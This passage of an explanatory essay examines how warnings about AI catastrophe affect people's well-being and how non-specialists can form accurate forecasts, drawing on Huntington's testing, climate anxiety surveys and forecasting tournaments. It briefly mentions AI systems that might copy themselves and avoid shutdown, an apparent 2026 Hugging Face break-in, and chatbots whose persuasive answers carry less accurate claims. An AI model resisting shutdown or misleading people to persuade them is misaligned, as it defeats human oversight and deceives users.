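Longer studies are less comforting. Researchers in the Dutch city of Leiden followed 142 people who had taken the test, and 104 of their partners, for up to ten years. Those with the gene felt much more hopeless a week after the result, then recovered, and were most hopeful at about 18 months. As the usual age of onset approached, their hopelessness rose again, and after seven to ten years it was higher than before the test. Their partners followed the same pattern. People without the gene felt great relief at first, then gradually moved back towards how they had felt before the test.

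Only 56 of the 181 at-risk people who entered the Dutch study stayed to the end. Carriers who left after getting their results had been more distressed before the test than those who stayed, so studies that report little harm may have lost the people who suffered most. Some of the later distress may also come from the disease itself, since carriers become more prone to depression in the years before they fall ill.

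Reactions also vary a good deal around these averages. In *Do Attachment Style and Emotion Regulation Strategies Indicate Distress in Predictive Testing?*, which covered 98 people tested for Huntington's or one of two similar disorders, typical distress was low throughout, but carriers were more distressed than non-carriers at the second follow-up. *Predictive genetic testing for Huntington's disease* cites people whose anxiety and loneliness during the process disrupted their days. NR Times' *Study sheds light on emotional toll of genetic testing for Huntington’s* (2026) summarises interviews from eight other studies, in which people described fear and grief before the test and many described a renewed sense of control afterwards.

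### How people plan when they don't find out

*Optimal Expectations and Limited Medical Testing*, by Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey, used data on 1,001 people in the United States and Canada who were at risk of Huntington's disease and hadn't taken the genetic test for it when they joined a study that began in 1999. Only about 7% took the test over the next ten years. Cost can't explain much of this, because the laboratory charged $200 to $300, and the total was perhaps twice that with the consultations most centres required. The paper also found that untested people planned as if they were healthy.

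At each visit an investigator looked for early signs of the disease but didn't tell the volunteers what they had found. When the investigator was at least 99% sure that someone had it, that person put their own chance at 52% on average. About one in nine of them said there was no chance. The illness may have confused some of them, but people with mild signs, who were unlikely to be impaired, didn't adjust their estimates much either.

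People planned according to what they believed. Those who knew they had the gene were more than twice as likely to retire as those who knew they didn't, after allowing for age, sex and education, and they made far more changes to their finances and leisure. They were also more likely to become pregnant, perhaps because they didn't want to wait, though there were few such cases. Untested people hardly changed what they did, even when their symptoms gave them a more than 90% chance of having the gene.

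So ignorance had a downside that a questionnaire about distress would miss. Some of these people probably worked through their last healthy years when they would rather have stopped. Oster and colleagues don't call this a mistake, because they use Brunnermeier and Parker's model, in which hope can be worth some worse decisions. Whether it was worth it depends on the person, and these people can't easily judge, since most had put the question out of their minds.

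### What carries over to a shared danger

No test can tell people whether an AI catastrophe will happen. Reading about the risk can leave them as uncertain as the Canadians whose test results were uninformative. Those Canadians were in the group whose well-being fell.

The people who took the Huntington's test were also a small minority of those at risk. They had chosen when to take it, and a counsellor had prepared them for either result. Many of those who declined may have judged correctly that they would cope badly. Someone who comes across a warning about extinction on their phone has had no such preparation, so we can't assume they would be harmed as rarely as the people who took the test.

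A danger that everyone faces might be easier to bear than a private one, because others share it and there is no one luckier to envy. It could also be harder, because someone who expects human extinction can't take comfort in the people who will outlive them, as a woman with the Huntington's gene can. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler argues in *Death and the Afterlife* (2013) that much of what people do, from cancer research to having children, makes sense to them only because they expect others to carry on after they die.

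People can't choose which genes they inherit, so carriers have no reason to feel guilty about failing to prevent the disease. A catastrophe is partly preventable, so people who know about the risk can do something about it, but they can also blame themselves for not doing enough. Rob Wiblin's listeners, for example, may worry that they should have written another letter.

In the Dutch study, carriers grew used to the news and then became hopeless again as the illness drew near. People who learned about AI risk in 2021, when most forecasts put the danger far off, may likewise have come to terms with it and then had to do so again in 2026.

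### How worried people say they are

There are far more surveys about climate change than about AI. For *Climate anxiety in children and young people and their beliefs about government responses to climate change* (2021), Caroline Hickman and colleagues surveyed 10,000 people aged 16 to 25, a thousand in each of ten countries. Of these, 59% were very or extremely worried about climate change, and 56% agreed that humanity is doomed. More than 45% said their feelings about climate change harmed their daily lives, ranging from about a quarter in the United States to about three-quarters in India.

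These numbers are alarming, but they include anyone who reported harm in even one area, such as sleep, schoolwork or having fun. The respondents came from an online panel, and the campaign group Avaaz paid for the survey. Many of the young people in India and the Philippines had probably lived through dangerous heat or typhoons, so some of their distress may have come from the weather itself rather than from anything they read.

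In the early 1980s, adults asked similar questions about children and nuclear war. In the University of Michigan's survey of American high school seniors, the share who often worried about nuclear war rose from 7% in 1976 to 31% in 1982. Some psychiatrists concluded that the threat of nuclear war was damaging a generation. Others thought their colleagues were finding what they expected to find. Robert Coles, a child psychiatrist who had spent decades interviewing children, said the fear was common mainly among the children of well-off parents who were active in the peace movement, and that poorer children had more immediate worries.

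Surveys about AI are newer and cruder. The Pew Research Center's *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (2025) found that 50% of American adults were more concerned than excited about AI, up from 37% in 2021. In the American Psychological Association's *Stress in America 2025*, 57% called the rise of AI a significant source of stress, compared with 49% a year earlier. Neither figure separates fear of extinction from fear of losing a job, and people can call something stressful without being unwell.

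Most of these surveys are cross-sectional, meaning that researchers question each person once. When such a survey shows that people who worry about the climate sleep badly, there are at least three possible explanations. The worry may keep them awake. They may be anxious people who sleep badly and worry about many things. Or something else, such as a flood or a parent's unemployment, may have caused both. Surveying 10,000 people instead of 1,000 makes the percentages more precise but doesn't show which explanation is right.

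For *Fear of nuclear war increases the risk of common mental disorders among young adults* (2004), Kari Poikolainen and colleagues surveyed Finnish teenagers in 1991, around the time of the Gulf War, and again five years later. Those who had feared nuclear war at least once a week in 1991 were about twice as likely as the others to have a common mental disorder, such as depression or anxiety, at the second survey. The disorders measured later can't have caused the earlier fear. But an anxious temperament could have caused both the fear at 17 and the disorder at 22, so the study can't prove the causal claim in its title.

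*The Day After* is the closest thing to a test of how alarming information alone affects people, and it left some viewers more worried or hopeless for at least a couple of weeks. Overall, the evidence suggests that warnings cause lasting harm to only a minority of people, probably those who were already vulnerable.

### Whether mild illusions keep people well

The psychologists Shelley Taylor and Jonathon Brown argued in *Illusion and Well-Being* (1988) that mental health depends on certain illusions. They reviewed evidence that most people rate themselves more favourably than the facts allow, overestimate their control over events and are unrealistically optimistic about the future. In their view, these illusions help people to be happy, care for others and work productively, especially after a setback. If they were right, an accurate view of AI risk could be bad for a person.

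A second line of evidence seemed to support the same conclusion. In a 1979 paper subtitled "Sadder but wiser?", Lauren Alloy and Lyn Abramson had students choose whether to press a button, see whether a green light came on, and then estimate how much control they had over it. In some versions they had none, because the light came on just as often whether they pressed or not. Students with few signs of depression often thought they had a good deal of control when the light came on frequently or when it won them money. Depressed students' estimates were more accurate, a pattern researchers called *depressive realism*.

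Later work has found that this effect is close to zero. Michael Moore and David Fresco combined 75 studies with more than 7,000 participants in *Depressive Realism* (2012). Depressed and non-depressed people were both too positive on average, and the gap between them was only 0.07 standard deviations, which is too small to notice in daily life. In studies that compared people's judgments with an objective standard, the gap was 0.03.

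In *Sadder ≠ Wiser* (2022), Amelia Dev, Don Moore and colleagues repeated a version of the button experiment, following a plan they had published in advance. Among 248 people recruited online, those with more symptoms of depression overestimated their control more, the reverse of the original finding. Among 134 students, depression made little difference. There is no longer much reason to think that depressed people see the world accurately, or that an accurate view of it causes depression.

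Taylor and Brown's claim has held up better, though in a weaker form. Michael Dufner and colleagues, in *Self-Enhancement and Psychological Adjustment* (2019), pooled 299 samples with more than 126,000 people and found that those with inflated views of themselves tended to be happier and less depressed. But an inflated view is both favorable and mistaken, and either part could explain the result. Sarah Humberg and colleagues (2019) separated the two and found that thinking well of oneself went with better adjustment, while the error itself added nothing. A man who rates his intelligence at 8 does just as well if it is 8 as if it is 5.

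There is even some evidence that accurate expectations about the future are better for people. In *Neither an Optimist Nor a Pessimist Be* (2021), David de Meza and Chris Dawson compared the financial expectations of about 1,600 British people with their actual outcomes over 18 years. Those who forecast most accurately had the highest well-being. Optimists had lower well-being, and pessimists had the lowest. Some people may have been unhappy because their finances disappointed them, but the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that comfortable mistakes are good for people.

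These studies also concern people's views of themselves and their own prospects. Someone can think well of themselves, expect to enjoy the summer, and still believe there is a 5% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050. The people most at risk of a harmful error may be those who read several frightening articles and become certain of doom, since they feel dread without having an accurate view of the risk.

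### People who changed their plans

Journalists have documented a few people who acted on such fears. Alice Blair entered the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 2023 and later took permanent leave because she thought AI might kill her before she could graduate. *Fear of Superintelligent AI Is Driving Harvard and MIT Students to Drop Out* (Forbes, 2025) reports that she became a technical writer at the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, and didn't expect to go back. In the same article, Nikola Jurkovic gave a different reason for leaving early, saying that a student whose career will soon be automated loses a year of it for every year in college.

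Nate Soares, who runs MIRI, told The Atlantic in 2025 that he doesn't put money into a retirement account because he doesn't expect the world to be around. Nuclear strategists at RAND once reasoned the same way and were wrong, and it will take a few decades to find out whether Soares is wrong too.

Blair's choice looks better than Soares's across several possible futures. She gave up a valuable degree but could probably earn one later, and her job and experience would be useful in an ordinary world. Both also work on the danger, so their fears led them to a profession and colleagues. A nurse who stopped saving or put off having children for the same reason would have the loss without those benefits. Reporters look for striking cases, and nobody has followed a large group of such people to see how they fared.

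### What helps

The remedy campaigners recommend most is acting with other people. Sarah Schwartz and colleagues, in *Climate change anxiety and mental health* (2022), surveyed 284 American students and young adults. Those whose climate anxiety disrupted their thoughts and daily lives tended to have more symptoms of depression, but this link was absent among those who took part in collective action, such as joining a campaign group. Individual steps like recycling made no such difference. This survey was also cross-sectional, so people who aren't depressed may just find it easier to go to meetings. Still, people lose little by trying it, and the company might make meetings worthwhile even if the campaign fails.

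Cutting down on news is another simple step, but the evidence for it is mixed. After the Boston Marathon bombing of 2013, Alison Holman and colleagues found that people who took in six or more hours of coverage a day reported more acute stress than people who had been at or near the attack, though distress may have led people to watch more. In a stronger test, *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid a randomly chosen group of Americans to leave Facebook for four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections. They became slightly happier, by about 0.09 standard deviations, and knew less about the news. Someone who stops reading predictions of catastrophe every night might see similar effects.

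When worry won't stop, it is better to treat the worry than to keep arguing about AI. In a 1983 experiment, Thomas Borkovec and colleagues told students who worried a lot to save their worrying for the same half-hour every day. They spent less of the day worrying than students given no instructions. Therapists still use the method as part of cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), which teaches people to test anxious thoughts and give up habits that keep them going, such as looking for reassurance. Joseph Carpenter and colleagues (2018) combined 41 trials comparing CBT with a placebo and found that CBT had a moderate effect on anxiety and related disorders.

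People sometimes resist treatment because they think a therapist will tell them the danger isn't real, or will cure them of caring about it. A Swedish team tested internet-based CBT on 60 people who were distressed about climate change. Those who received it were less depressed and less stressed afterward than those who waited, and they did no less about the climate. The trial was small, but it suggests that therapy can relieve distress about a danger without changing someone's mind about it, so a therapist doesn't need an opinion on superintelligence to help someone who is losing sleep over it.

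Two weeks of low mood or loss of interest in almost everything is enough reason to see a doctor or therapist, and so is missing work, having panic attacks, or drinking to get through the evening. Doctors diagnose generalised anxiety disorder when someone has worried excessively on most days for six months, can't control it, and has symptoms such as poor sleep, tense muscles or trouble concentrating, but nobody needs to wait that long to get help. Someone who has had psychiatric trouble in the past few years should go sooner, since people with that history were among those most likely to come to harm after being tested for Huntington's disease.

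Anyone who is thinking about suicide needs help the same day, whatever they believe about the future. In the United States they can call or text 988, and in Britain and Ireland they can call the Samaritans on 116 123. Elsewhere, they can call the local emergency number.

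## Whether a non-specialist can form an accurate picture

Reading about a technology improves people's decisions only if it gives them a more accurate understanding of the world, and that is hard to get with AI. Among people who have studied AI for years, some think a catastrophe is more than a hundred times as likely as others do. A non-specialist who reads both sides could easily end up agreeing with the better writer, even if that writer is wrong.

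### When it makes sense to ignore a good argument

The blogger Scott Alexander read pseudohistory when he was young. Immanuel Velikovsky's *Ages in Chaos*, which rearranges the history of the ancient Near East, seemed to him obviously correct. Then he read the rebuttals, which seemed so devastating that he couldn't believe he had been fooled, and then the replies to the rebuttals, which convinced him again. Reading other pseudohistorians finally changed his mind. Each made a case that seemed unanswerable, but the cases contradicted one another. Noah's Flood, for example, can't be a memory both of the fall of Atlantis and of a change in the Earth's orbit. He concluded that he couldn't tell good arguments from bad ones about ancient history, and decided to believe the professors.

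In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, reposted on his old blog Slate Star Codex in 2019, Alexander recommends this attitude to most people most of the time. Psychologists use "learned helplessness" to describe an animal that stops trying to escape because nothing it tried ever worked. Alexander applies the term to a person who has stopped weighing certain arguments for the same reason. Such a person can admit they have no answer to a swindler or terrorist recruiter and still refuse to go along.

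Probability theory supports him. By Bayes' rule,

odds after hearing an argument = odds before × (chance of an argument this convincing if the claim is true ÷ chance of one if it is false)

Someone who gives a claim a 5% chance of being true starts with odds of 1 to 19. If a clever writer could make the claim sound just as convincing when it was false, reading a convincing argument for it should leave the estimate at 5%. If such arguments are twice as common for true claims as for false ones, the odds become 2 to 19, or about 9.5%.

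Alexander's advice works well for ancient history because the professors mostly agree, but there is no such agreement on AI. People can't stick with their earlier opinion if they never had one, and treating an unfamiliar danger as impossible is also a strong claim.

Eminent people can be wrong too. A law student who commented on the essay had been researching eugenics and found the old legal and scientific arguments for compulsory sterilisation very convincing. In 1927 the US Supreme Court upheld a sterilisation law, and the only dissenter, Pierce Butler, gave no reasons. Alexander advises people both to distrust clever arguments and to defer to distinguished experts, but in this case the first habit might have led a citizen to side with Butler, while the second would have led them to accept the law.

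He also admits that society needs some people without this defence, because only they can discover that something basic and widely accepted is false. But a person can use the defence selectively, and it is most useful against drastic steps. Someone who can't refute the case for an AI catastrophe can decline to empty their savings over it and still write a letter or raise their estimate of the risk a little. They can also look for evidence other than the argument itself, such as whether the people making it have predicted anything correctly.

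### Making time to think

Andrew Critch gives nearly the opposite advice. He wants people to work the question out for themselves. Critch founded the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a non-profit that supports research on threats to humanity. *Taking AI Risk Seriously* (2018), by the LessWrong writer Raemon, reports Raemon's conversations with him.

Critch thinks that people can achieve things in four uninterrupted hours that they can't in scattered half-hours, and still more in a whole week. He increases the time in stages, for example by spending half an hour working out whether four hours on a problem would be useful. He writes down his plans to see his assumptions, and shows the plans to two to four people who think differently from one another. If they all find a plan sensible, he takes that as evidence that it is worth carrying out.

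He also told Raemon that anyone with three years of comfortable savings should quit their job and study AI full-time, probably for six months to two years. He meant this for people who can teach themselves without a course and aren't busy with something equally important. For Ron Theusch, the truck driver, better forecasts would be very unlikely to make up for a year's lost wages. Raemon more realistically suggests that people starting out spend three hours thinking about AI, and then perhaps a full weekend.

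Raemon noticed that in these talks Critch would say something that sounded ridiculous, they would argue for an hour or two, and Raemon would end up agreeing. Being persuaded this way feels the same whether the other person is wiser than you or is simply wrong. Raemon also admits that an embarrassing part of his own forecast came from what clever people he respected seemed to think, and that those people may have been copying each other. Thinking for longer doesn't fix this if everything you read comes from one circle. Still, his 2018 forecast that AGI within ten years was plausible seemed early then and seems much less so now.

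### A tournament about extinction

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute tested whether debate would lead knowledgeable people to agree. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October with 169 participants, about half of them superforecasters and half experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), which uses the results to estimate biological risk, participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in groups, superforecasters with superforecasters and experts with experts. The organisers then merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts, and everyone debated and forecast again. Participants could earn cash bonuses for persuading others.

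According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023), the median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6%, and the median superforecaster put it at 1%. The forecasting tournament that produced these estimates counted a population below 5,000 as extinction. The two groups' estimates also differed for each cause.

| Cause of extinction by 2100 | Experts on that subject | Superforecasters |
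|---|---|---|
| AI | 3% | 0.38% |
| Engineered pathogens | 1% | 0.01% |
| Nuclear war | 0.55% | 0.074% |

*Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger et al., 2023) reports that months of debate and millions of words hardly brought the experts and superforecasters closer. The format may partly explain this. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who took part, thought the organisers had spread the discussion too thinly over 59 questions. He noticed nobody with much expertise in machine learning, and found that many superforecasters thought recent progress in AI was hype (quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*). The experts also weren't typical of their fields, and half of them dropped out. About 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which has long worried about extinction, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

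The researchers also surveyed members of the public. Those who answered in odds, as "1 in" some number, put the chance of extinction about a million times lower than those who answered in percentages. Most respondents probably had no estimate beforehand and chose a number that looked normal on the scale they were given.

Alexander, who had put the chance of extinction from AI at 33%, considered whether he had to accept the tournament's much lower figures. He would want a person who doubts vaccines to defer to experts, so refusing to do so himself seemed hypocritical. But McCluskey's account of the sceptics' arguments didn't impress him, and he lowered his estimate only to between 20% and 25%. He joked that he was copying the experts and superforecasters, who had refused to defer to each other.

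### Why the two sides stayed apart

In the institute's later study of 22 people, worried experts and sceptics barely moved towards each other, and Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues also looked into why. They could largely rule out lack of effort and misunderstanding, because the typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the typical worried participant 31, and each group could summarise the other's case well. The worried group's median estimate fell from 25% to 20%, but three of the six who lowered their estimates attributed the change to the attention AI was getting from politicians and the public after the release of GPT-4, not to anything a sceptic had said.

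Different expectations for the next few years explained little of the gap. One of the best questions the researchers found was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could do things like copy itself and avoid being shut down. They estimated that learning the answer in 2030 would close only about 5% of the gap. The sceptics gave little weight to theory but said real demonstrations would change their views. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 is closer to such a demonstration than anything they had seen in 2023.

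The groups agreed more about the distant future. The worried group saw a 40% chance that AI would do severe harm in the next thousand years, such as extinction or a huge fall in population, and the sceptics saw a 30% chance. But the worried group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping events by 2045, and the sceptics by 2450. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly. The worried group began from the fact that the arrival of a more intelligent species, such as humans, has often wiped out less intelligent ones. They also trusted long chains of reasoning. The sceptics were wary of them, which is a mild form of the attitude Alexander recommends.

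Counting how many experts are worried doesn't resolve this either. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed AI experts and found that those who knew least about AI safety ideas worried least about catastrophe. They may worry less because they haven't heard the arguments, or people who were already worried may be more likely to study AI safety.

### How the forecasts turned out

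The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* scores 38 of the tournament's shorter-term questions that now have answers. Forecasters underestimated progress in AI and overestimated progress in green technology. For the AI questions, the table gives the probability that each group assigned to what happened.

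| Question | Superforecasters | Experts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold-medal score by AI at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | Happened in July 2025 |
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% | Higher than expected |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% | Higher than expected |
| Score on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% | Higher than expected |
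| Cost of a kilogram of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, 2024 | $4.50 | $3.50 | $7.50 |
| Tonnes of carbon dioxide captured from the air, 2024 | 320,000 | 600,000 | 10,000 |

Over all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts did about equally well. A comparison group of educated members of the public did far worse, scoring at about the 3rd percentile of participants. But individual superforecasters and experts did not beat two simple rules, one predicting that nothing would change and the other that the current trend would continue. The median of everyone's forecasts was also much more accurate than a typical participant's. A non-specialist can apply the simple rules and take a median of forecasts without special talent.

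People who follow AI closely have sometimes predicted its progress accurately. At the end of 2024 and the start of 2025, a survey collected forecasts from 421 people, most of whom expected very capable AI soon and feared it. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that they predicted a top score of 40% on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard maths problems, and the actual top score was 40.7%. They expected three leading AI companies to reach $16 billion in annualised revenue, but the companies reached $30.4 billion. They also expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did. Concern about a danger can lead people to overestimate how many others share it.

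Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, assesses 18 months of AI forecasts. He thinks superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI researchers somewhat less, and only company leaders were too optimistic, though not by much. Todd founded 80,000 Hours, so the conclusion suits him, but he includes his own mistakes. He had expected a score of 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, and the top score was 94% by September. In late 2024, the median forecast among over 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics in about 2054. OpenAI claimed to have solved one in September 2026, though mathematicians could take years to confirm it.

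These results are good reason to distrust anyone who is sure that AI will progress slowly, but they are much weaker evidence about extinction. In the 2022 tournament, people who did well on the short-term questions were no more or less worried about extinction than people who did badly. Epoch AI found that forecasters who expected AI to outdo humans at everything by 2030 made about as accurate predictions for 2025 as those who expected it later.

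### A method for non-specialists

A non-specialist can use this evidence without becoming an expert:

1. Write down a probability and a date, in both forms, such as "5%, or 1 in 20, by the end of 2025". Doing both guards against the effect of wording.
2. Name something you might observe that would change the number, and decide roughly how much, before it can happen.
3. Compare several forecasts of the same event, and check how each defines it. Zvi points out that people who talk about AI "timelines" may mean the time until AI can do all AI research, until humans can no longer change course, or until everyone is dead. Use the median of the forecasts that match.
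4. Check how each forecaster did on similar questions in the past.
5. Ask who gains from each claim, and whether anyone without that interest has confirmed it.

The Olympiad forecast shows how this could have worked. The competition gives the world's best school mathematicians six problems. Suppose a maths teacher asked in autumn 2022 whether an AI would reach the gold-medal standard by 2025. The two groups in the tournament had put the chance at 2.3% and 8.6%, but she couldn't have seen their answers until the following year. She could have found estimates from earlier in 2022, when Paul Christiano gave 8% and Eliezer Yudkowsky at least 16%. She would have needed to check what each estimate counted as success, because Christiano gave only 4% to an AI solving the hardest problem, which a gold medal doesn't require.

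She could also have checked how earlier forecasts had turned out. In 2021 the researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of AI's best score on the MATH test by mid-2022. The forecasters expected about 13%, and the actual score was about 50%. This was a reason to choose a number towards the upper end of the range, so suppose she wrote down 10%.

She might have chosen to watch for an AI coming within a point or two of gold a year early. Suppose she gave this a 60% chance if AI was going to win gold in 2025, and a 6% chance if it wasn't. In July 2024, Google DeepMind's systems scored 28 points, one short of gold. Her odds of a 2025 gold would have risen from 1:9 to 10:9, or about 53%. If she had thought a near miss was weaker evidence, and had put the chances at 40% and 10%, she would have ended at about 31%. The near miss should also count for less because the systems took up to three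 days on some problems, while students get nine hours in total.

In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind both announced gold-medal scores. Both companies had a strong commercial interest in the news. The Olympiad's markers had graded Google DeepMind's answers, while OpenAI had hired former medallists to grade its answers, so Google DeepMind's result was safer to rely on. Neither system solved the sixth problem, which was the hardest. Christiano had given an AI an 8% chance of winning gold, which happened, and a 4% chance of solving the hardest problem, which didn't.

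The teacher would have ended closer to the truth than either group in the tournament, even though she could not solve an Olympiad problem herself. Extinction forecasts can't be checked against marked results every year, as Olympiad forecasts can, so the method may leave her with a wide range, such as 1% to 20%, and a short list of events that would move her estimate within it. That can still be enough for her to choose among the steps open to her.

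### Training

Short lessons can help non-specialists make more accurate forecasts. In forecasting tournaments that the US intelligence agencies funded from 2011, Welton Chang, Barbara Mellers, Philip Tetlock and a colleague gave a random group of volunteers under an hour of training. It taught them, among other things, to start from how often similar events have happened and to average several estimates. In each of four years, the trained volunteers were between 6% and 11% more accurate than the others. Most of the questions were about world politics and could be answered within a year, so the training may help less with dangers that have no precedent.

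Taking part in forecasting tournaments may also reduce political polarisation, according to work by Tetlock, Mellers and Hal Arkes that Tim Harford mentions in his column on AI forecasting.

Learning to check sources also helps. Sam Wineburg and Sarah McGrew watched historians, Stanford students and professional fact-checkers judge unfamiliar websites. The historians and students tended to read the page itself closely, and a polished logo or scholarly tone often fooled them. The fact-checkers quickly left the page to find out what others said about the organisation behind it, and reached better conclusions in less time. This habit addresses some of Alexander's worry, because it doesn't require readers to out-argue a skilled writer.

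### Learning from chatbots

A chatbot can explain unfamiliar terms at any hour and answer repeated questions, and AI systems now make good forecasts. Harford reports that on ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's ongoing forecasting test, superforecasters score 68.9, the best AI forecasters 68.8 and ordinary people 62.8. In September an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest with hundreds of entrants, for the first time, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) says that reports of AI overtaking superforecasters lose the nuance. Good Judgment has an interest in saying this because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but readers can check the claim against the full survey it cites.

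Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) reports that about a year earlier, AI forecasters did significantly worse on questions with an "if" in them, and that experts still think they trail the best humans. Someone deciding whether to support a safety law needs to ask this kind of question, because they need to know how much the danger will fall if the law passes.

Advice from a chatbot can improve people's forecasts. Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues gave 991 people a chatbot to use while making predictions. People with a strong model were 24% to 28% more accurate than those with a weaker one that gave no numerical forecasts, even when the researchers had told the strong model to be overconfident and ignore how often similar events happen. So people may benefit partly from having to explain and reconsider their views, whatever the quality of the advice.

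Chatbots can also change minds on contested subjects. Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand had more than 2,000 Americans who believed in a conspiracy theory discuss it with GPT-4 Turbo, which tried to talk them out of it. Their belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect was still there two months later. A professional fact-checker reviewed a sample of the chatbot's claims and found almost all of them true.

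The same ability can also mislead people. In a 2025 study of nearly 77,000 people in Britain, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues compared 19 models arguing about hundreds of political issues. The models were most persuasive when they packed their answers with factual claims, and the methods that made them more persuasive also tended to make those claims less accurate. Someone who asks a chatbot for the case that AI will kill everyone may get a list of confidently stated claims, some of them wrong. The chatbot's maker also has a commercial interest in what people believe about AI, which is another reason to ask more than one company's model.

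A reader can reduce the risk by using the same wording to ask for each side's best case, checking the sources for any claim that matters, and asking which facts both sides accept. It also helps to write down a probability before and after the conversation. If it rises from 5% to 30%, the reader should be able to name the new fact that changed it. If they can't, they have probably been persuaded rather than informed, and should go back to 5% until they find such a fact.
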